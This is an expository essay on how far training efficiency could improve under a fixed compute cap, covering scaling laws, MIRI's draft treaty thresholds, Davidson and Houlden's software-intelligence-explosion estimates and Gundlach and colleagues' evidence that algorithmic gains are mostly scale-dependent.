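# Theoretical limits on training efficiency at a fixed compute budget

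## Training budgets, loss and what a limit on efficiency means

Training efficiency is how much capability an AI developer gets from a given amount of computation. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Developers have improved these models partly by using more computation and partly by using it more efficiently, with new algorithms and cleaner data. The gains from efficiency presumably have a limit. That limit matters most if the amount of computation cannot grow, as would happen under several proposals for governing AI that cap the computation anyone may use to train a single model.

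### Computation and loss

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about a hundred of these chips a year, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed.

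Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Training reduces a score called the loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if the token that comes next had probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. The overall loss is the average over text the model has not seen. A loss of 1.9 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% on the right token, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

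### The scaling law

How far does the loss fall as compute grows? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to a formula with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would suffer because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen finitely many tokens. On a fixed budget a developer can shrink either penalty only by letting the other grow, since 6ND has to equal C. At the best split, both penalties fall with compute at the same rate, as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (α = 0.339, β = 0.285) put that exponent at −0.155. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek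 Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the result on one line:

L(C) = 1070 · C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, rounded. The rest is reducible loss, which better training can remove. The factor 1070 only sets the level of the reducible loss. The exponent determines how quickly returns diminish. Using ten times the compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes nearly ninety times the compute.

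At 10^24 FLOP the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.20 nats, for a total of 1.90. At 10^26 FLOP it gives about 0.10, for a total of 1.80. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about a tenth of a nat. These figures assume that compute is split well between model size and training data. With the same constants, a good split at 10^24 FLOP is roughly 52 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens.

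Loss is not a direct measure of capability, so a drop of a tenth of a nat may matter more than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities improve whenever loss falls, some abruptly. They model scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, as an S-shaped function of loss. On such a curve, the same small drop in loss can change the score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model's starting loss.

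The formula's constants are not settled. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares the original values with those from a re-analysis by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, who claimed to correct errors in the fitting. The re-analysis gives a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178. With those values, the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP is 0.14 instead of 0.20, so the new fit alone cuts the estimated room for improvement by nearly a third. An influential earlier law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, had no floor, so loss fell indefinitely as C^−0.057. Pearce and Song show that this shape fits well over the small models Kaplan's team studied if one leaves out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as that team did. However, a good fit over that range is weak evidence about loss far beyond it.

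Later work supports this. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports formulas fitted to runs that all used the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%. *Skaling* (2026) offers a replacement formula that cut the error in predicting larger models to about a third on one large collection of runs, though the two formulas did about equally badly on the most distant predictions there. The worked numbers below use the 2022 constants, which remain a convenient common basis for comparison.

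### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gains from a given number of training FLOP. Data quality counts towards it here, because training on better text produces a more capable model with the same budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. On the researchers' fitted formula, Gopher's reducible loss is about 0.27 nats and Chinchilla's about 0.23, a gap that would otherwise have taken roughly three times the compute to close. Most of the improvement came from a better split of compute between model size and data.

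Effective compute is training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a recipe from the reference date needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.90, and a newer recipe needs only 2.5 × 10^23. The newer recipe is four times as efficient, so a developer who uses the full 10^24 FLOP on it has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. This is equivalent to running the old recipe on four times the budget, and it lowers the reducible loss from 0.20 to 0.16.

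The example assumes that the factor of four holds at every scale, which is disputed. It also assumes that the training text stays the same. Changing the training data changes the constants in the formula, including the floor, so converting data improvements into effective compute is less exact and has to be based on performance on tasks. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure.

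A limit in FLOP also differs from a limit in dollars. Gundlach and colleagues model a developer with a fixed sum of money. Each year, cheaper chips multiply the developer's effective compute by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Under a FLOP limit, cheaper chips save money but don't allow a larger run, so only the algorithmic factor remains.

### Two kinds of bound

People who speak of a limit on training may mean a floor on loss, a level that no amount of effective compute can bring a model below. In the formula above, that floor is 1.7 nats per token on that kind of text.

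An efficiency ceiling limits how much effective compute a developer can get from one FLOP in the first place. If the best possible recipe beats the reference recipe by a factor of 100, a developer with 10^24 FLOP tops out at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and the reducible loss stays at 0.10 however brilliant the research. The height of the ceiling makes a large difference:

| Highest possible efficiency gain | Effective compute from 10^24 FLOP | Reducible loss left | Total loss |
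| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 100× | 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 1,000× | 10^27 | 0.07 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000× | 10^30 | 0.02 | 1.72 |

With a ceiling at 100×, half of the reducible loss survives and the floor hardly comes into play. With a ceiling at a million, about an eighth survives, and the floor does most of the limiting. (The lower rows are long extrapolations. Chinchilla itself, at just under 10^24 FLOP, was the largest run Hoffmann and colleagues had to check against, and they noticed some curvature at high budgets.)

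Estimates of the floor on loss come from fitted curves and from how predictable text is. Arguments about the ceiling on efficiency rely on comparisons with other learners, especially humans, whose brains use roughly 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning by common estimates. Data can affect both bounds. More effective compute does little to lower loss when there is little left to learn from the text, and text dense with useful information increases how much a model learns from each FLOP.

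### Two directions of progress

A developer can use an efficiency gain to get more capability from the same number of FLOP, or the same capability from fewer. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* defines algorithmic progress as needing less compute for the same result, and most published growth rates use the same definition. In the fourfold example, one number describes both uses, but they matter to different people.

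For a developer already at a compute cap, training the same model with less compute does little beyond saving money. Efficiency gains matter mainly when they produce a better model from the full compute allowance, and those improvements have diminishing returns. If efficiency tripled every year, the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP would fall from 0.20 to 0.17 in the first year and take about four years to halve.

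By contrast, a developer far below the cap, with 10^22 FLOP, needs a hundredfold efficiency gain to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. If efficiency triples each year, the long-run rate for 2012–2023, that takes a little over four years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models of 2023–2025, which would shorten the wait to between fourteen and twenty months. That estimate includes post-training (the further training a model gets after its main run on text) and measures how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. It does not measure how fast the best model on a fixed compute budget improves, which could be slow even if catching up is very fast.

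### Why a cap raises the question

Most existing rules use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission and carry out evaluations, but may still train the model. A compute cap would forbid training above a set limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is much more detailed and includes a full example text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so.

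The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and a FLOP estimate, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. It mainly targets models that predate the agreement, many of which were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and already have public weights. The coalition cannot stop people from using those models, but it can forbid large modifications.

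MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sets a low limit on training compute, 10^24 FLOP, and estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. FLOP can be estimated beforehand and checked from outside. MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how much compute a dangerous system would need. Scaling laws cannot settle the question because they predict loss, which would still have to be linked to real abilities, and because they assume fixed algorithms and data quality when both are improving fast. MIRI therefore sets the limit below the existing frontier as a precaution. It also expects a year or two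 to pass before any such agreement takes effect, during which 10^24 FLOP will become enough to train more capable models.

The team describes what remains as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with any illicit research that follows. The risk depends on the efficiency ceiling. A cap holds capability near the level negotiators chose if the ceiling is low, but if it is high, the cap only slows progress, and someone has to keep lowering the cap or stop the research.

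Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into general-purpose training methods that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to get there. A technical body sorts this research into work it monitors and work that is banned. Training runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm is a sign of a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to police other restricted research.

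Their case for this unusual restriction starts with the compute needed for a given capability, which falls threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, until consumer machines became a concern. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips (an Nvidia data-centre chip) outside monitored facilities. A training run of 10^24 FLOP on such a cluster takes two years, long enough that someone might notice. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would reduce it to 10^22 FLOP, which takes about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute from the start.

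None of this establishes how high the limit on efficiency is. One argument that it is well above current practice, from Scher and colleagues, is that humans learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more data-efficient algorithms are possible.

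## The view that training could become many orders of magnitude more efficient

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the comparison with human learning to estimate that when AI first becomes able to do all of an AI company's research, training will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the efficiency ceiling. One OOM is a factor of ten, so the remaining gain would be between a factor of a million and a factor of ten quadrillion.

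Davidson and Houlden mainly ask how fast AI would improve if it did its own research on a fixed stock of chips. The answer is relevant to a compute cap because in both cases progress has to come from software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean everything except hardware: the network's design, the training algorithm, the data, the prompts and the programs that let a model use tools. Davidson and Houlden use the word the same way, but their estimate of the ceiling covers only training efficiency.

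### From an automated researcher to the brain

The estimate starts with a hypothetical system that Eth and Davidson call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Davidson and Houlden define it as AI that replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour as before.

They assume that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP on their figures (10^15 FLOP/s over thirty years). They also assume that a FLOP spent running ASARA does as much useful research as a FLOP in an expert's brain, so the difference in training compute would be purely a difference in training efficiency. On these assumptions, ASARA's training takes 10^28 / 10^24 =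 10^4 times as much compute as human learning, which makes it 4 OOM less efficient.

ASARA's definition nearly implies the assumption of equal usefulness. Suppose the company runs ASARA at 10^21 FLOP/s, a speed at which 10^28 FLOP of training takes about four months. This is a million brains' worth of computation. If the company had a thousand human researchers, it now has a thousand brains' worth for each of them, close to the 900 in the definition. Davidson and Houlden still call this a "very toy calculation", and they widen the gap to between 2 and 6 OOM because both FLOP figures could be far off.

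The 10^28 FLOP figure is a guess about the future, but the same calculation can be done with an existing model. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that were enough for ASARA, the gap to human learning would be a factor of 500, or 2.7 OOM, near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. But Grok 4 can't replace a company's researchers, so 2.7 OOM understates the gap between its training and a human's. Larger runs may already have happened, since Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no estimates for the closed models of 2026. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, a run of 10^28 FLOP would come a little under two years after Grok 4.

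Under this method, a less efficient ASARA leaves more room for improvement. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a March 2025 research note from Forethought, the research group that also published Davidson and Houlden's paper, illustrates the effect. The note started from a then-hypothetical GPT-6. It assumed that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP and the gap to human learning at 5 OOM. It then added Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOM for improvements beyond the brain, which gave a total of 9 to 15 OOM, and used the midpoint of 12 as its headline estimate.

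The only new input to the 12 OOM figure is a larger assumed training run, so it is not an independent estimate. The note is more useful for comparing software with other sources of progress. Forethought estimates that better chips could add about 6 OOM of effective compute before reaching a physical limit on energy use, and that making more chips could add about 5 OOM using energy captured on Earth. Under a cap on training FLOP, only the 12 OOM from software would count.

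### Beyond the brain

The other part of the estimate is how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of improvement.

Three of the arguments concern what people learn from. First, the brain may have had far too little experience for its size, in which case a smaller network with more data could do as well with much less computation. Second, much of a person's experience is irrelevant to any particular job. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study of the subject, and spent some of their years of study on poetry and history. Third, the relevant material could be much better. A good teacher already makes learning far more efficient, and AI could write even better courses, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability.

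The remaining four concern the learner:

- **Physical constraints.** Signals cross the brain slowly. The brain cannot reuse one set of connection strengths in several places, as transformers do, and each synapse adjusts only to what happens nearby, whereas the usual training method for neural networks updates every part of the network together.
- **Human variation.** Some people are much cleverer than others, so combining the mutations responsible, and adding more of the same kind, might produce a far better brain. Davidson and Houlden use a rough conversion in which doubling the computation in lifetime learning is worth about 30 IQ points, which makes 100 points worth a factor of ten.
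- **Better learning algorithms.** Evolution searches blindly, and the human genome has room for only about 10^9 bits of instructions. AI could write much longer algorithms, or build some knowledge in directly so that the model need not learn it.
- **Coordination.** People have to put their thoughts into language to work together. Copies of an AI could pass their internal states to each other.

The table gives the range for each gain and multiplies the low ends and the high ends as it goes down.

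| Source of gain | Range | Product of low ends | Product of high ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More data | 10–100,000× | 10 | 10^5 |
| More relevant data | 3–10× | 30 | 10^6 |
| Higher data quality | 3–300× | 90 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Freedom from physical constraints | 3–100× | 270 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Human variation | 3–10× | 810 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× | 2,430 | 9 × 10^12 |
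| Coordination | 3–10× | 7,290 | 9 × 10^13 |

This rounds to 4 to 14 OOM. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect they have counted some gains twice, so they lower the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOM between ASARA and the brain gives their final range of 6 to 16 OOM.

Davidson and Houlden's large cut from 14 to 10 OOM is a judgement. The original upper bound requires all seven gains to reach the top of their ranges together, which is unlikely if they are independent. If each gain is also equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOM, with its centre near 9. The trimmed range of 4 to 10 OOM is centred on 7, so Davidson and Houlden are being cautious by the standard of their own guesses, provided that the gains don't overlap much. The estimate also depends heavily on the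 data shortage, without which the other six gains come to between 3 and 9 OOM.

### What this would mean at a cap

Davidson and Houlden mean these as gains in capability from a fixed amount of training compute, which are the gains that matter when compute is capped. They think there is much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability, because such reductions eventually reach hard limits. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

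The 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues happens to equal the compute figure for a human lifetime. If training became as efficient as human learning, a developer could produce something like a human expert within the limit, and on this view efficiency could still improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The treaty relies on 10^24 FLOP being too little for superintelligence, which would then seem unlikely, even at the low end of the estimate.

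Gains this large would eliminate nearly all of the reducible loss. Under the 2022 scaling law, the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP falls to 0.02 nats after a gain of 6 OOM and to less than 0.001 after 16. Davidson and Houlden work with capability rather than loss. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years, which is a strong assumption when so little reducible loss remains.

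### How the ceiling works in the growth model

Davidson and Houlden use the ceiling in a simple model of how software improves once AI does the research. Let S be the level of software, L the amount of research labour and C the compute available for experiments, which they hold constant. Then

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

R is the total research input, and a, b and c are constants. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because many researchers working at once duplicate effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

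After ASARA arrives, L grows in proportion to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In the equation, this makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα−β), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λα is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

The ratio of the two, r = λα/β, is the return to research, roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With the median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, just enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

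If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To avoid this, the model subtracts a constant amount from r at each doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, counted in doublings, r has fallen by half. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress therefore stops accelerating after a gain of less than 2 orders of magnitude and slows from there.

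By Davidson and Houlden's measure, software has recently doubled every three months, and they expect ASARA to speed that up about eightfold, with a range of 2 to 32. In the median case, the first doubling then takes about 11 days. They treat one OOM as one year of recent AI progress and count four doublings to the year, which puts the median ceiling 44 doublings away. This conversion is only roughly right, since four doublings make a factor of 16 rather than 10. Doublings get slightly faster until the eighth or ninth, which takes about 10 days, and then slow down. The 26th takes about 34 days and ends the first year. At the old rate, 26 doublings would have taken six and a half years. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so they would count this as a little over three years of overall AI progress.

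The full results come from many random draws of the inputs:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure of their estimates seriously. They count a thousandfold increase in effective compute as three years of progress. Making ten years of progress in one year would require the limit on software efficiency to be more than 10 orders of magnitude away, and returns to research to stay high until software gets close to that limit. They consider this possible but unlikely. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement or a wholly new approach to AI.

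The height of the ceiling mainly affects where progress ends up, and has less effect on the first year. With everything else at its median, a ceiling 6 years of progress away allows about 19 doublings in the first year, or about 2.4 years of overall progress. A ceiling 16 years away allows about 31 doublings, or about 3.9 years. A policymaker who wanted a cap to last for decades would care more about where progress ends up than about the first year. These speeds don't carry over to a world with a cap, because they depend on ASARA already existing, and Davidson and Houlden's version took 10^28 FLOP to train.

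The ceiling also affects the estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 to count gains in capability and post-training, and lower it to 1.7 because hardware is no longer growing. They then lower it to 1.2 to account for the ceiling. If r falls from 1.7 to zero over 10 OOM, it loses 0.17 per OOM, and they expect about 3 OOM of progress by 2030. If the ceiling is 6 OOM away, the same arithmetic gives an r of about 0.85, and progress slows from the start. A low ceiling would therefore weaken the case for rapid acceleration more than the simulations show, because the simulations draw r and the distance to the ceiling separately.

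### How far to trust the range

Davidson and Houlden say the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and call the distance to the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of several of the gains. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, so it is hard to see why better learning algorithms should be worth 3 to 30 times and not 3,000. Some of the gains might also be close to nothing. If the 10^24 figure is about right, the brain is a working example of a learner more efficient than ASARA. The gap between ASARA and the brain is therefore better supported than the further 4 to 10 OOM beyond the brain, for which nobody has an example.

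Double counting could be a bigger problem than the cut to 10 orders of magnitude allows for. If genes make some people smarter by giving them a better learning algorithm, then human variation and better algorithms are partly the same gain. More data, more relevant data and better data also overlap, since a shortage of experience matters less when the experience is well chosen. Coordination is an odd item to include, because it makes a team of AIs more productive but doesn't obviously make training any one of them more efficient.

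It is also unclear whether the gains combine. Present AI systems already have several of the advantages on the list. Developers can give them as much data as their size calls for, and transformers already share weights and update the whole network together. Yet by Davidson and Houlden's reckoning, ASARA would still be 4 OOM less efficient than the brain. The brain must therefore be doing something else well enough to outweigh the advantages it lacks. To reach the ceiling, developers would have to identify what that is and add it to a system that keeps the machine advantages. This may be possible, but if the brain learns quickly from little data partly because it is so large for the amount of experience it gets, then giving a similar system more data for its size would lose some of what makes the brain efficient.

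Gains of this size have little historical precedent. Davidson and Houlden note that the training efficiency for matching GPT-2 rose by about 2 OOM in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Even MIRI's fastest estimate for catching up with existing models, 60 times a year, is only about 3.6 OOM over two years. Most of the 6 to 16 OOM would have to come from improvements unlike any on record. Such improvements are possible, since the field is young and AI systems doing research might find things that people haven't, but the lack of precedent is a good reason to put more weight on the low end of the range.

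Research could also stall well short of the ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later Forethought paper, examines the loop time, which is how long it takes an AI system to build a better one. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the loop time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Faster-than-exponential progress would therefore probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop, however much the software could still be improved. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training has to get faster as progress does, and the results hardly changed. However, in that version training time can halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum.

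The steady decline in r is also a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, or they might collapse much earlier if finding later improvements takes enormous experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run.

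## The view that efficiency gains are small unless compute grows

Training algorithms became about three times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, by the usual estimate. The compute used in leading training runs has also grown about fourfold a year. If much of the efficiency gain appeared only because the runs got bigger, past progress is a poor guide to what research could achieve with a fixed compute budget, and an efficiency ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away looks less plausible.

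The main evidence for this view comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small language models with old methods to see where the gains came from. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

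### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a model and measure how much worse it performs. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is very poor, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%, and a transformer can reach it with about 10^15 FLOP.

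The largest gain from any single component, 1.87×, came from rescaling the network's internal signals to a steady size before each layer instead of after it. Using a modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) instead of a simpler one gave a gain of 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17×, and the choice of learning rate schedule less than 1.05×.

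The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to imitate a 2017 transformer, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times they would have predicted by multiplying the separate effects. They suspect that the components of a modern model suit one another, so a single old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in an old one.

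Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of language model that transformers replaced. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. At this small scale, the whole change from LSTM to modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, or 6.3 in the paper's first version. They then added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network on each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is still less than 100×, far below 22,000×.

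### A gain that grows with compute

The missing gains could appear at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at eight sizes, up to 29 million and 11 million parameters respectively, and tuned the learning rate for each. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained. The transformer's reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067.

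That small difference in exponents has a large effect. Write the reducible loss as A·C^−a for the LSTM and B·C^−b for the transformer, with b greater than a. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs a larger amount of compute, C′, such that

A · C′^−a = B · C^−b

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the transformer's efficiency gain:

G(C) = C′/C = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

With the fitted exponents, b/a − 1 is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the gain is 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP, it's about 115 at 10^18 FLOP and about 4,100 at 10^22 FLOP. The improvement is scale-dependent because the exponents differ. If they were equal, C would drop out of the formula and the gain would be the same at every scale.

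The formula doesn't include time, so a developer limited to 10^22 FLOP who switches from LSTMs to transformers gains the factor of 4,100 once, and G(C) stays constant as long as C does. If the developer's compute grows every year, the measured gain over LSTMs also grows every year, even with the same algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing budgets. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers.

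The other large scale-dependent gain came from rebalancing model size and data. Kaplan's 2020 scaling law had led developers to put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into data, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones.

For the compute frontier of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues combine the gains as follows:

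| Change | Efficiency gain | Grows with compute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's law | 725× | yes |
| Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | yes |
| All other changes | 2.6× | no |
| Total (before rounding) | 6,930× | |

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 6,930×, which also appears in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is about a third of Ho's 22,000×. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 2,700×, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360× and the scale-dependent share to 88%. Sensitivity checks in the revised version give totals from 485× to 35,860×, so the experiments could explain all of Ho's figure or leave a factor of 45 unexplained. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported than the total.

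### How much a fixed budget would have gained

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies these results to a world in which compute stops growing. The paper's first version gives an efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP throughout. With compute fixed, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155× would still have come from the switch to transformers.

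Developers have already made that switch, so the gains that matter for a future cap are those made since, and on this evidence they are small. The modern transformer was 1.33× as efficient as the imitation 2017 one, and the two scaled almost identically, so the gap should stay small in larger runs. Including another factor of 2 for mixture of experts, the total gain is about 2.7×. Under the 2022 scaling law, that would lower the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP from 0.20 to 0.17.

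*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, gives a slightly higher estimate. It includes tricks that they left out and puts the combined gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than 10×, or about 30% a year. A 10× gain would lower the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP to 0.14.

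The essay separates these improvements from optimizations for particular hardware, such as spreading work across chips more efficiently or storing numbers with fewer bits. New hardware always gives engineers more to optimize, but the gains on any given setup are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing, has similarly claimed that programmers soon exhaust what each generation of hardware allows. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two former Epoch AI researchers, doubt that software alone could bring more than one OOM of progress.

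Under a limit on FLOP, these optimizations, like cheaper chips, save time and money but don't allow a larger run. The limit on how well engineers can use a chip is therefore weak evidence about the efficiency ceiling for training FLOP. It's better evidence about a world with a fixed stock of chips, where saving time does allow a larger run.

If the low estimates of efficiency gains are right, a cap on training compute would stay effective for longer than its designers expect. Forethought argues that the threefold yearly efficiency gain behind Scher and colleagues' proposed research restrictions partly reflects growing compute. If so, the cap would be more effective on its own, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

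### What the small estimates leave out

The frontier figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to about 10^23. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale might change with scale. The LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. If so, more of Ho's 22,000× would need another explanation, such as better data or many small improvements, and some of those might work on a fixed compute budget.

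Mixture of experts is a more immediate problem for the claim that efficiency has improved little since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant gain of at most 2×. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP, both rising with compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about 7×. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's own summary of the Gundlach paper read other experiments as showing 3× to 6×, depending on how small a part of the network handles each token. The commenter added that these models need several times more data per parameter in use, and that comparisons that ignore this will underestimate them. Using 7× instead of 2× raises the total gain since 2017 at 10^22 FLOP from 2.7× to about 9×. The gain from mixture of experts does depend on scale, but developers could still get it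 under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

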